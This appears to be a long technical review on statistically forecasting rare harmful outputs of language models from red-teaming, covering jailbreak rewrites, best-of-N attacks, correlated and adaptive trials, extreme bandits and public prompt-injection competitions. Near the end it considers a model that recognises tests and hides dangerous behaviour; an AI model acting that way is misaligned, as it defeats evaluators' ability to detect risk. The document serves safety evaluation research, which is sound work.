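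The same study shows mathematically that general measures of similarity can't rule out such errors. Two distributions can be almost identical by those measures and still differ by any amount at the one-in-n query, once n is large enough. A limit on the tail itself is more useful. If high scores are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the evaluation, the evaluator can correct for the shift by forecasting for a deployment ten times as large, though the ordinary errors of the forecast remain.

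Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model rather than the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into evaluation and deployment parts and train the model to make the forecast accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared error on held-out passwords by a factor of about 60. A gentler version for the WildChat prompts reduced it by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 held-out sets. The idea is promising but needs safeguards. When training could raise risk scores as well as lower them, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The researchers also tested the trained models only on the kinds of prompts used in training.

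### New wordings of the same requests

The main misuse results for Claude are based on fixed sentences, but a model's answer can contain the same information in different words. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any answer that a judge would score as harmful, using importance sampling so that they needed fewer answers. They used another model, Grok-3, to rewrite 309 harmful queries in 25 ways each while keeping the meaning. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewrite raised the estimated probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 0.19.

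They put a random 30% of the 7,725 rewrites in an evaluation set and the other 70% in a deployment set. If F(t) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most t, their forecast of the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds t is

1 - F(t)^n.

They report that this matched the deployment set well, but they show the agreement as a graph and give no average error.

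The random split made the task easier than forecasting for new requests, because rewrites of the same query could fall on both sides. The chance that all 25 rewrites of a query landed in the deployment set was 0.7^25, or about one in 7,500, so almost certainly every request in the deployment set also appeared in the evaluation set with different wording. The test therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests.

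Angell and colleagues also did not fit an extreme-value curve, so their result isn't evidence for or against one. Their formula can't extrapolate beyond the highest evaluated probability. With about 2,300 evaluation queries and 5,400 new ones, it forecasts a 90% chance that at least one new query exceeds t if a single evaluation query did, and a zero chance if none did. But by the rule of three, an evaluation with no query above t is compatible with a true chance as high as 99.9%.

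### Repeated attempts at the same queries

An evaluator may also want to know what happens when people try the same request many times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the share of harmful queries that succeed at least once in N attempts. If each attempt at a query succeeds with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 - p)^N. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution across queries. Averaging over that distribution gives, for large N,

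share that succeed ≈ 1 - c N^(-a),

where a is the same Beta parameter as before and c is a constant that depends on a and b. Suppose that a is 0.4 and that 20% of queries still fail after 100 attempts. The formula then predicts that 8% will still fail after 1,000 attempts and 1.3% after 100,000.

This forecast depends on the queries that almost never succeed, which the parameter a describes, whereas the worst-query forecast depends on those that succeed nearly every time, which b describes. As u approaches zero, the chance that p is below u falls like u^a, so 1/p, the average number of attempts a query takes to succeed, has a Pareto-type tail with index a. Feng and colleagues often found values of a below 1, for which the mean of 1/p across queries is infinite.

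They fitted the Beta model to 100 attempts at each of 159 queries and predicted the share of queries that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Over twelve combinations of attack method, target model and judge, the average error was 1.66 percentage points. Treating each query's observed success rate as exact gave an average error of 12.04 points, mostly because a query with no successes in 100 attempts then has a predicted success rate of zero. In one case, the true share was 92.6%, the simple method predicted 77.2% and the Beta model 89.4%.

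These errors are much smaller than those in the worst-query forecasts, but the problem is also easier. The number of attempts grew only tenfold, the queries stayed the same, and the forecast was an average over all queries instead of an extreme. Feng and colleagues warn that the fit may change with a different set of queries. The Beta assumption also implies that every query eventually succeeds. If a model would never comply with 5% of the queries, the share of queries that succeed would level off at 95%, and 100 attempts per query might not reveal that.

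### Frequency and severity

In each of these studies, the researchers forecast how often or how readily a behaviour occurs, not how much harm it does. In the Claude misuse tests, the behaviour was a fixed sentence or a key word, and in the WildChat test it was a single offensive word. An insult with an elicitation probability of 0.9 gets a higher risk score than working instructions for a weapon with a probability of 0.01. The tail index of Y describes how densely elicitation probabilities cluster near 1, and need not be related to the tail index of deaths or dollar losses.

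*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure probability by the query volume to get the expected number of incidents, but this doesn't show how severe they would be. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, a billion queries would produce 10,000 incidents. Suppose each incident costs at least $1,000 and losses follow a Pareto law. The largest loss would typically be around $460,000 if alpha is 1.5, but around $10 million if alpha is 1. If the estimated failure rate were ten times too low, as in many of the Claude forecasts, correcting it would raise the first figure to about $2.2 million. In this example, not knowing alpha matters more than a tenfold error in the frequency, and the frequency data don't help to estimate alpha.

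An evaluator could forecast an exceedance probability directly by counting only outputs that would cause more than a stated amount of harm, such as 50 deaths. Someone would then have to decide whether the harm from each output would exceed that threshold. The judges in these studies look for particular words or rate how helpful an answer would be to someone with bad intentions, which isn't enough information to decide this.

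## What changes when trials are correlated?

Red-team trials are seldom independent. Evaluators write many paraphrases of one template, sample several answers to each prompt, or score every turn of a conversation, and a harmful result in one trial makes harmful results in related trials more likely. Often a single judge scores every trial, so all the scores share that judge's errors. Trials can be correlated in these ways even if the red team never adapts to its results. How much the correlation reduces the information in the sample depends on whether the evaluator wants to know a failure rate or a worst case.

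### Leadbetter's conditions

Leadbetter, in *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences*, studied maxima of observations that are *stationary* instead of independent. In a stationary sequence, any stretch of 100 trials has the same joint distribution as any other. Leadbetter considered two restrictions on the dependence:

- The *mixing condition* limits dependence at long range. Knowing that one stretch of trials stayed below a high level must hardly change the chance that a distant stretch also stays below it.
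- The *anti-clustering condition* limits dependence at short range. When one trial exceeds the level, another exceedance nearby must be very unlikely.

If the mixing and anti-clustering conditions both hold, the maximum has the same limit law as it would for independent trials. Paraphrases of one template can easily break the anti-clustering condition. But Leadbetter found that under the mixing condition alone, any limit for the maximum still belongs to the Fréchet, Gumbel or Weibull family, and that one number largely describes the effect of the clustering.

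### The extremal index

Let tau = n(1 - F(u)) be the expected number of exceedances of a high level u in n trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of no exceedance is about e^(-tau). If they are stationary and mixing, it is usually about e^(-theta tau), where theta is between 0 and 1. This theta is the *extremal index*. Since e^(-tau) is about F(u)^n,

P(M_n ≤ u) ≈ F(u)^(n theta),

so the maximum of n dependent trials behaves like the maximum of n times theta independent ones.

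Theta comes from the way exceedances cluster. Leadbetter showed that the average cluster contains 1/theta exceedances, so n trials produce about theta tau clusters. The clusters occur almost independently, so the chance of seeing none is e^(-theta tau). *Some variations on the extremal index* (Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which each value in a series is the largest of three neighbouring random numbers. Each very large number appears three times in a row, so theta is 1/3.

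Suppose an evaluator writes ten paraphrases of each of 1,000 templates, and paraphrases of the same template always have the same severity. Then theta is 0.1, and for the maximum, the 10,000 trials are equivalent to 1,000 independent ones. Bücher and Segers give the factor by which the scale changes as theta^(1/alpha). With alpha = 1.5, this is 0.1^(2/3), or about 0.22. For an exact Pareto tail starting at 1, the typical maximum falls from 464 to 100.

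Theta depends on how many paraphrases exceed a high level together, not on how many the evaluator wrote. For example, if the evaluator wrote ten paraphrases and an average of two exceed that level whenever any do, theta is 0.5.

Ordinary correlation doesn't determine theta either. For example, each turn's severity in a long conversation might be 0.9 times the previous turn's severity plus fresh random noise. If the noise is normal, theta is 1, because a very high severity fades before another large shock arrives. If the noise has a Pareto tail, the formula from Buriticá and colleagues gives theta = 1 - 0.9^alpha, which is 0.27 for alpha = 3 and 0.15 for alpha = 1.5. Heavier tails produce larger clusters because one enormous shock keeps many later turns above the level.

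### A clustered test and a varied deployment

If the deployment is more varied than the test, clustering in the test makes the deployment look safer than it is. Suppose the model fails on one template in 5,000, whatever the wording. A test with 10,000 unrelated prompts would miss this failure 14% of the time. A test with 1,000 templates and ten paraphrases of each would miss it 82% of the time. A billion unrelated queries in deployment would produce about 200,000 failures.

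Correlation also makes the worst tested severity less informative. After 10,000 independent trials, another 10,000 independent uses would have a 50% chance of setting a new record. If theta is 0.1 in the test, this chance rises to 10,000/11,000, or 91%.

Forecasts from block maxima have the same error. With the exact Pareto tail x^(-1.5) and theta = 0.1, the fitted curve would give a typical scale of about 215,000 for the maximum over a billion uses. That is correct if the deployment is as clustered as the test, but if the uses are independent, the correct figure is a million. Fitting threshold exceedances avoids this bias because it estimates the tail of a single trial, although clustering still makes the estimate less precise.

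Ignoring correlation can also overstate the risk. Offshore engineers often treat successive wind and wave conditions as independent, although they are correlated over several days. *The effect of serial correlation in environmental conditions* (Mackay, de Hauteclocque and colleagues, 2021) reports that this overestimates the size of extreme events at a given return period. One storm can produce several exceedances, which the engineers count as independent events.

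Something similar could happen in a deployment if users copied a jailbreak from one another. A billion independent uses have a 63% chance of exceeding the once-in-a-billion severity at least once. With theta = 0.1, the chance is about 10%, but exceedances would occur in clusters averaging ten. The expected number of exceedances is one in both cases, so clustering makes a bad outcome less likely without reducing the average harm.

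### Failure rates and the design effect

Survey statisticians have a different correction for clustered samples. If m results from one cluster each have variance v and any two have correlation rho, their average has variance

(v/m) [1 + (m - 1) rho].

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size for estimating a failure rate. With rho = 0.1, Kaur calculates a design effect of 1.9 for clusters of 10 prompts and 3.4 for clusters of 25. A test with 10,000 prompts would then have about 5,300 or 2,900 effective trials, respectively.

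The design effect describes the variance of an average, so Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into an exact formula such as the rule of three. Kaur recommends a *beta-binomial* model, in which each cluster has its own failure rate drawn from a Beta distribution. For example, a model with a 0.1% harm rate has a 59% chance of passing 520 independent prompts. If the prompts came in families of ten with rho = 0.1, that chance would rise to about 70% under the beta-binomial model. The shortcut of using 520/1.9 = 274 independent prompts gives 76%, so it weakens the evidence from a clean result more than the beta-binomial model does.

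The design effect can't replace theta, because rho averages over all failures and usually reflects mostly the mild ones. Suppose 1% of prompts cause a failure, and one failure in a hundred is catastrophic. Mild failures occur independently across paraphrases, but a catastrophic failure affects all ten paraphrases of a template equally. Then rho is only about 0.01 and the design effect is 1.09, so the evaluator would conclude that clustering hardly matters, even though theta is 0.1 for the largest severities.

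The table compares the effective number of trials in a test with 10,000 nominal ones.

| Dependence | For an average or failure rate | For the maximum, in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten paraphrases, always the same result | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ten paraphrases, only catastrophic failures shared | 9,200 | 1,000 |
| Conversation with 0.9 carry-over, Pareto noise, alpha = 3 | 530 | 2,700 |
| Conversation with 0.9 carry-over, normal noise | 530 | 10,000 |

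### Prompts or answers

Sampling several answers to each prompt creates another kind of cluster and raises the question of whether the failure rate is per prompt or per answer. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic tested 328 held-out prompts and reported four cases in which the model's response was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. If each prompt counts as one trial, the failure rate is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

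But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Users receive answers, so a claim about deployment needs the rate per answer. The model card doesn't give the number of harmful answers, but if each of the four prompts drew between one and five, the rate was between 0.24% and 1.2%. Kaur reports that, according to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of the answers to it, which suggests strong correlation within that prompt.

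Dividing the 4 flagged prompts by the 1,640 answers would give the wrong harm rate unless each flagged prompt drew exactly one harmful answer. Treating the answers as independent would also produce an interval of about 0.07% to 0.62%, which is too narrow and too low. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the documents described the dependence between trials.

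The rate per prompt rises with the number of answers sampled, so it isn't a fixed property of the model either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) discusses a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreaking method and 31% for another. The researchers judged the most harmful-looking of 392 answers to each prompt for the first method, but a single answer for the second. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time.

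Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts, unaltered, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. With 50 answers per prompt at a high sampling temperature, which makes answers more random, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. An earlier study with a different judge had reported 31% from one answer each. The rate per answer is useful for describing ordinary users, and the chance of at least one success in 50 is useful for describing someone who keeps retrying the same prompt. An evaluator has to say which of the two a confidence interval covers.

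### Estimating tails from dependent trials

Statisticians can estimate theta from stationary data. The simplest method cuts the sequence into blocks and divides the number of blocks that contain an exceedance by the total number of exceedances. If 200 exceedances fall in 20 blocks, the estimate is 0.1. *Weak convergence of a pseudo maximum likelihood estimator for the extremal index* (Berghaus and Bücher, 2016) analyses a version with separate blocks and one with overlapping, "sliding" blocks, and shows how to estimate the uncertainty. In the paper's simulations, the sliding version outperformed other block methods.

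Evaluators know which prompts came from the same template, which gives them an advantage over people who study wind or share prices. But two templates may rely on the same trick, so counting templates can overstate the number of independent trials.

The evaluator also has to choose a threshold for estimating theta. *Bias correction for estimators of the extremal index* (2011) warns that without an objective way to choose it, any particular estimate is difficult to justify. Navarette-Ancona and Tawn (2000), in *A comparison of methods for estimating the extremal index*, point out that the limiting value of theta may not describe the dependence at levels of practical interest, and they also consider an index that varies with the threshold. In the conversation with normal noise, for example, theta is 1, but when a turn exceeds the severity that only one in 10,000 turns exceeds, the next turn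 also exceeds it about 36% of the time.

Clustering widens the error bars on alpha. If 200 exceedances consist of 20 clusters of ten identical severities, the Hill estimator has a relative standard error of 22%, compared with 7% for 200 independent exceedances. A common response is *declustering*, which usually means keeping only the largest severity in each cluster. Fawcett and Walshaw (2012) call this extremely wasteful of data. In their simulations, using every exceedance gave more accurate and precise return-level estimates, if they estimated theta appropriately.

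Block maxima also remain usable. Bücher and Segers proved that, for a given number of blocks, dependence leaves the large-sample standard deviation of the fitted alpha unchanged. The blocks must be long enough that their maxima are almost independent and each maximum is close to its limit law. If identical paraphrases make theta = 0.1, a block of 580,000 trials is only as good as 58,000 independent ones. To get 243 blocks with an approximation error of 0.01, the running example would then need about 140 million trials instead of 14 million. Bücher and Segers also found larger errors in simulations of dependent series than in independent samples of the same size, and acknowledge that their conditions are hard to check for many common models.

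### Dependence that doesn't fade

Some kinds of dependence make these methods fail, but slowly fading correlation doesn't always do so. *Measures of serial extremal dependence and their estimation* (2013) notes that the extremal index theta is 1 for some normal sequences whose correlations fade too slowly to have a finite sum. It therefore argues against using correlations to define long-range dependence for extremes.

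Leadbetter describes a more troublesome sequence, due to Laurens de Haan, in which each shock fades by one unit per trial, so a shock of 100 lasts about 100 trials. Larger shocks last longer, so the average cluster grows without limit as the threshold rises, and the extremal index theta is 0. If the shocks have tail index 2.5, single trials have tail index 1.5, but the maximum follows a Fréchet law with index 2.5. Going from 10,000 trials to a billion then multiplies the typical maximum by 100, while an evaluator who used the single-trial index would expect a factor of about 2,150. Leadbetter also cites a sequence that has no extremal index.

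For red-teaming, the more likely problem is the judge. Suppose an automated judge estimates losses in dollars and multiplies every true loss by the same unknown factor. Low scores in the first thousand trials make low scores more likely in the last thousand, however far apart they are, which violates the mixing condition. The Hill estimator depends only on ratios of losses, so the estimate of alpha is unaffected, but the return level is off by that factor, and running more trials narrows the interval without correcting the error.

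Pass/fail results have the same weakness. If the true failure rate is a, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

(share of failures caught) × a + (share of safe answers wrongly flagged) × (1 - a).

In their example, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rates average 46% for one and 60% for the other because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. They cite an earlier study whose judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely did so with other models. They recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system.

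When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of safe answers would flag about ten in 10,000 trials of a safe model. Missed failures are more dangerous. If the judge catches only half of all failures, at random, then seeing no flags in 10,000 trials puts an upper bound of 0.06% on the failure rate, instead of 0.03%. If the judge never detects some kind of harm, a result with no flags puts no bound on the rate of that harm, however many trials are run.

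## What changes when the red team adapts?

In adaptive red-teaming, each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones, so the evaluator can't plan all the attempts in advance, as they could with a set of correlated trials.

For i.i.d. trials, the worst of n severities is at most x with probability F(x)^n. This formula requires that every attempt draws from the same severity distribution F, that the attempts are independent, that n doesn't depend on the results, and that the model doesn't change. An adaptive test can violate all four conditions, and the resulting errors differ in direction.

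### Where the i.i.d. derivation fails

Suppose a red team has many attack strategies, half of which succeed in 1% of attempts and half in 50%. The team tries each strategy once, then makes nine more attempts with each one that worked. About 42% of all its attempts succeed, whereas using every strategy equally often would give 25.5%. The attempts no longer all come from the same distribution F, because most of the later ones use the stronger strategies. The red team's overall failure rate is therefore higher than the rate for users who don't select strategies this way, and the worst severity it observes is usually higher too.

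The same rule has the opposite effect on the record of a single strategy. If a strategy succeeds in 10% of attempts, then nine times out of ten the first attempt fails and the team moves on, recording a success rate of 0%. Otherwise the team makes ten attempts and records an average of 1.9 successes, or 19%. The recorded rate therefore averages 1.9%, less than a fifth of the true rate. The error arises because the number of attempts depends on earlier results, so the team never corrects an unlucky start.

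In *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) proved a general version of this result. In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several sources and sees only the result from that source. If high results lead the learner to sample a source more often, the source's sample mean underestimates its true mean on average. In *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020) extended this to the whole distribution function, so the observed share of a strategy's severities above any given level is also too low on average.

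The formula for the maximum also fails when attempts depend on earlier results, because the chance that the next attempt stays below x then depends on what the team has learned. The extremal index can't correct for this because it applies to stationary sequences, and the results of a team that learns will drift.

Many testers stop once they find a failure, which makes n depend on the results. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the tester stops at the first success, Shin and colleagues show that the observed success rate averages

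p log(1/p)/(1 - p).

Suppose a tester stops at the first failure and reports one divided by the number of attempts as the failure rate. When the true rate p is 1%, the reported rate averages 4.7%. When p is 0.1%, it averages 0.69%, about seven times too high. If the tester also has a limited budget, the direction of the error depends on whether the test found a failure. With p = 1% and a limit of 100 attempts, the reported rate averages 7% among tests that find a failure and is zero for the 37% that find none. Shin and colleagues similarly warn that when a company drops products after a disappointing trial, the observed averages for those products are too low, rather than too high as usual.

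Stopping early also makes the worst observed severity too low. Suppose severities have the exact Pareto tail x^(-1.5) and the team stops at the first severity above 100, which takes 1,000 attempts on average. The median of the worst severity it reports is about 160. If it had made 10,000 attempts without stopping early, the median would have been about 590.

Finally, developers may patch the model between rounds, so no single F describes it across rounds. Including failures from before the patch overstates the current model's failure rate, while repeating the old attacks understates it. Suppose a model has 1,000 separate flaws, each triggered by one prompt in 100,000, for a total failure rate of 1%. A test with 10,000 prompts would reveal only about 95 of the flaws. After the developers fixed those, the model would still fail on about 0.9% of prompts. Running the same 10,000 prompts again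 would show no failures, and the rule of three would wrongly put the rate below 0.03%. A fresh sample of 10,000 prompts would produce about 90 failures.

### A rare strategy with a heavier tail

Changing the mix of strategies matters most when their tails differ. Suppose 99% of ordinary attempts use a strategy with the exact Pareto tail x^(-1.5), and 1% use a strategy with the tail x^(-1.2). The combined tail function is

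0.99 x^(-1.5) + 0.01 x^(-1.2), for x above 1.

The heavier strategy contributes more than half of this only when x^0.3 is above 99, which requires a severity x above about 4.5 million. About one in 4.8 billion ordinary attempts exceeds that level.

A passive test with 10,000 attempts would include about 100 that use the heavier strategy. The worst of those 100 would typically have a severity of about 46, compared with about 460 for the worst of the other 9,900. Applying the Hill estimator to the 270 largest severities would give an alpha of about 1.49, with a standard error of 0.09, and a forecast of about 1.1 million for a billion uses. If users keep the same mix of strategies, the true return level is 1.4 million, so the error would be modest. But if all billion uses involved the heavier strategy, the return level would be about 32 million.

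This mixture belongs to Hall's class, with alpha = 1.2, beta = 0.3 and D = 99. By the earlier formula for block size, each maximum would have to be taken over about 2 × 10^16 attempts for the Fréchet law with the limiting alpha to be accurate to within 0.01.

When a red team finds the strategy with the heavier tail and starts using it more often, it changes the mixture weights and therefore the distribution of the maximum harm.

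| Share of attempts using the heavier strategy | Severity above which it dominates | Typical worst of 10,000 attempts | Return level for a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 million | 480 | 1.4 million |
| 10% | 1,500 | 630 | 5 million |
| 50% | 1 | 1,300 | 18 million |
| 100% | all severities | 2,150 | 32 million |

If the share rises during the test, a single curve fitted to all the results will give an alpha between 1.2 and 1.5. That alpha depends on both the model and how quickly the team switched, so it doesn't describe either ordinary users or determined attackers. Correcting for the change requires knowing the weights.

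The team would do better to record which strategy it used in each attempt. If both tails are exactly Pareto, even the 100 results from the heavier-tailed strategy in the passive test would be enough to estimate its alpha with a standard error of about 0.12. The difference from 1.5 would be 2.5 standard errors, enough to justify further attempts.

### Extreme bandits

An *extreme bandit* algorithm automates this kind of search. The learner again chooses among several sources, but only the largest value found counts. In *Extreme bandits*, first presented in 2014, Carpentier and Valko (2026) suggest using one to look for compromised computers on a network. A red team could treat each attack strategy as a source.

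They assume that every source belongs to the class that Carpentier and Kim used for confidence intervals, where the departure from a Pareto tail shrinks at least as fast as x^(-beta). They also need alpha above 1, because otherwise the expected maximum is infinite. Under these assumptions, the expected maximum of n samples is approximately

(Cn)^(1/alpha) Γ(1 - 1/alpha),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For 10,000 attempts with a single strategy from the mixture, this gives about 1,240 when alpha is 1.5 and 12,000 when alpha is 1.2.

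Their algorithm, ExtremeHunter, works as follows:

- Sample every source a minimum number of times.
- Estimate 1/alpha and C for each source, with a margin of error for both.
- Put the upper ends of those margins into the formula for the expected maximum.
- Sample the source with the highest result, update its estimates and repeat.

Sources with few samples have wide margins, which raise their scores and make the algorithm more likely to sample them again before dropping them.

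Carpentier and Valko measure success by *extreme regret*, the expected maximum from always sampling the best source minus the expected maximum that the algorithm achieves. As a fraction of the best source's expected maximum, they prove that for large n the regret shrinks at least as fast as

n^(-b/((b + 1) alpha)),

where alpha belongs to the best source and b is a lower limit on the relative exponent, beta/alpha, of every source. With alpha = 1.2 and b = 1/3, a thousand times more attempts would reduce this bound by a factor of about four.

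Carpentier and Valko note that b can't be learned from the data, for the same reason that adaptive confidence intervals for alpha are impossible, so the user has to supply it. They set b to 1 in their experiments, which would exclude the running example because its relative exponent is 1/3.

The guarantee also needs a very large sample. With b = 1, the minimum number of samples per source grows like (log n)^6. Ignoring a constant, that is about 610,000 when n is 10,000, far more than the total number of samples available. The theorem therefore provides little assurance for a test with 10,000 samples, although the algorithm did well in simulations of that size.

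One simulation shows why red teams shouldn't rank strategies by their average harm. The first two of its three sources followed exact Pareto distributions with indices 1.5 and 3. The third returned zero 80% of the time and otherwise followed a Pareto distribution with index 1.1. The third source has a lower mean than the first (2.2 versus 3), but its typical maximum over 10,000 samples is higher (about 1,000 versus 464). A standard bandit algorithm that maximizes the average eventually sampled mostly from the first source and did worse than ExtremeHunter.

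Comparing the largest severity from each strategy isn't reliable either. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann, 2022) shows that this comparison improves slowly when the tail indices are close. For exact Pareto tails with indices 1.2 and 1.5, the strategy with the heavier tail (index 1.2) has a 10% chance of producing the smaller maximum after 10,000 attempts with each strategy. After a million attempts each, the chance is still 3.4%.

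One proposed method divides each source's results into batches, takes the largest value in each batch and compares a quantile of those values, such as the median. With 100 batches of 100 attempts, the chance of ranking these two strategies wrongly falls below one in 100,000. The method doesn't need b, and requires only that one source's tail eventually stays above the others by some constant factor. But if that happens only at very high severities, the batches have to be very large.

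Without assumptions about the tails, no policy for choosing among sources is guaranteed to do better than dividing the samples equally among them. In *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits*, Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2015) proved that for any policy there are K sources on which, however long it runs, it sometimes needs about K times as many samples as someone who knew the best source.

Nishihara and colleagues also point out that the best strategy to sample from can depend on the number of samples. Suppose one strategy always causes harm, with tail x^(-1.5), and another causes harm in only 1% of attempts, with tail 0.01 x^(-1.2). Over 10,000 attempts, their typical maxima are 464 and 46. The maxima are equal at ten billion attempts, and beyond that the second strategy's is larger. The best strategy for a red team with a small budget would therefore differ from the best one for a very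 large group of attackers.

Researchers are still improving these algorithms, often for purposes other than safety. *Put CASH on Bandits* (2025), for example, reports that its MaxUCB algorithm outperformed earlier extreme bandits on benchmarks for automated machine learning. A better algorithm would help a red team find severe failures with fewer attempts, but it wouldn't give an upper limit on harm. The regret guarantee is relative to the best source on the team's list, so it doesn't cover strategies that nobody listed. Even if the team has found the heaviest tail and sampled it n times, another n samples have a 50% chance of producing a worse failure than any seen so far.

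### The campaign as the trial

Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the tester chooses each prompt in response to the last answer. To get a second independent trial, the evaluator has to start again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information.

When a red team adapts, each attempt depends on earlier results, so the sample size is the number of independent campaigns, which is much smaller than the number of attempts. If 10,000 attempts make up 200 independent campaigns and none succeeds, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 1.5% on the success rate per campaign. Treating the attempts as independent would give an unjustified limit of 0.03% per attempt. After only five failed campaigns, the 95% upper limit per campaign is 45%.

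Evaluators can also compare whole campaigns to estimate the chance of a more severe result without a tail model. Suppose an evaluator records the highest severity from each of five campaigns, and these and later campaigns are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of their results is equally likely. The earlier formula for the chance of a new record then gives the next campaign a 1/6 chance of exceeding the highest severity from the first five, and 100 further campaigns a 95% chance of doing so at least once. These figures hold however much the testers adapt within a campaign, but not if later attackers start from what earlier ones learned.

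Counting campaigns doesn't show how much a failed campaign should reassure an evaluator. For that, Kaur replaces the two harm rates in the likelihood ratio for clean trials with two probabilities for campaigns. One, q1, is the chance that a campaign draws a harmful output from an unsafe model, and the other, q0, is the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. After n independent campaigns without a harmful output, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

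[(1 - q1)/(1 - q0)]^n.

Kaur calls the evidence from one failed campaign its *discrimination*,

kappa = |log2[(1 - q1)/(1 - q0)]|,

measured in bits. One bit of evidence halves the odds when q1 is larger than q0.

Suppose q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. An evaluator who started with a 50% probability that the model was unsafe would lower it to 10%. To get the same evidence from a fixed benchmark with harm rates of 0.1% for an unsafe model and 0.05% for a safe one, the evaluator would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a harmful response.

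A high success rate alone doesn't make a failed campaign strong evidence. If q1 is 0.9 but q0 is 0.85, five failed campaigns divide the odds by only 7.6. If both are 0.9, a failed campaign provides no evidence, because the method works equally well on safe and unsafe models. An evaluator who reports only how often an attack succeeds omits q0, which readers need to tell these cases apart.

These probabilities are illustrative, and real ones are difficult to estimate. Kaur recommends measuring q1 on a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Estimating q0 is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. An upper limit on q0 is still useful, since it gives a lower limit on kappa.

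Contests can provide rough positive controls, because at least some players succeed. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active participants and 11 challenges. About 98% solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last one. If each participant's effort counts as a campaign, and nobody could beat a system without the weakness (q0 = 0), one failed campaign would divide the odds that the introductory weakness was present by about 50. For the last challenge, it would take six failed campaigns to divide the odds by 10. This calculation is optimistic because it treats participants as independent and ignores false alarms, but it shows how much the strength of the evidence depends on the difficulty of the attack.

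Repeating campaigns also helps less if they share a weakness. Kaur raises the possibility that a model recognises tests and hides its dangerous behaviour. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an unsafe model would do this in all the campaigns. It would then have at least a 20% chance of producing no harmful outputs in any of them, so a clean result could reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by at most a factor of five. Even a thousand campaigns couldn't provide the hundredfold reduction that Kaur's formula gives for three independent ones.

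### Evidence from large competitions

Public competitions show how much a success rate depends on what counts as a trial. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants tried about 1.8 million times to make 22 models violate policies. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The success rate per user session was 12.7%. The rate per target behaviour was 100%, because participants repeatedly elicited every behaviour from every model.

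If an analyst treated all 1.8 million attempts as independent, the 95% interval around 3.4% would extend only about 0.03 percentage points on each side. That interval would be much too narrow, because participants averaged 900 attempts each and could learn from them. It also wouldn't measure the chance that an attacker succeeds after repeated attempts.

In another competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Independent attempts would produce the same pattern, but these were not independent, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. The overall success rate can stay constant even when individuals improve, for example if successful participants move on to harder targets while newcomers arrive.

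The same competition gives a reason to doubt that campaigns are exchangeable, because a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. If one tester in 20 is exceptionally skilled, a team of five has a 77% chance of including none. The 1/6 figure is still correct for another tester drawn from the same population, but it is too low for an attacker known to be among the best.

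### What optimisation can establish

Some researchers go further and optimise directly for the behaviour they fear, by searching over prompts or by *fine-tuning* the model (training it further). Any failure found by searching prompts gives a lower limit on the worst possible harm, as it would in a random sample. A failure found in a fine-tuned model gives a lower limit for the original model only if the original can also fail that way.

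Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red-teaming as an "existence proof", which can be valuable even though it doesn't measure how often failures occur. Kaur calculates that if a procedure would wrongly report a dangerous capability with probability 1%, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model has it by 100.

Jones and colleagues object that optimisation can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and that it can also miss failures, either because it searches the wrong kind of input or because it gets stuck before reaching the worst one. Their own misuse tests have a different weakness, because the tests assumed adversaries who don't adapt.

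The objection about rarity is strong for accidents but much weaker for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can run the same search, or copy the prompt once someone publishes it. Rarity gives less protection against a search when attackers learn more from failed attempts. They would need about a trillion attempts to find a one-in-a-trillion input if they learned nothing from failures, but only about 40 if each result let them rule out half of the remaining inputs. Kaur thinks the most important open question about the limits on what clean tests can prove is how quickly adaptive search can find rare harms.

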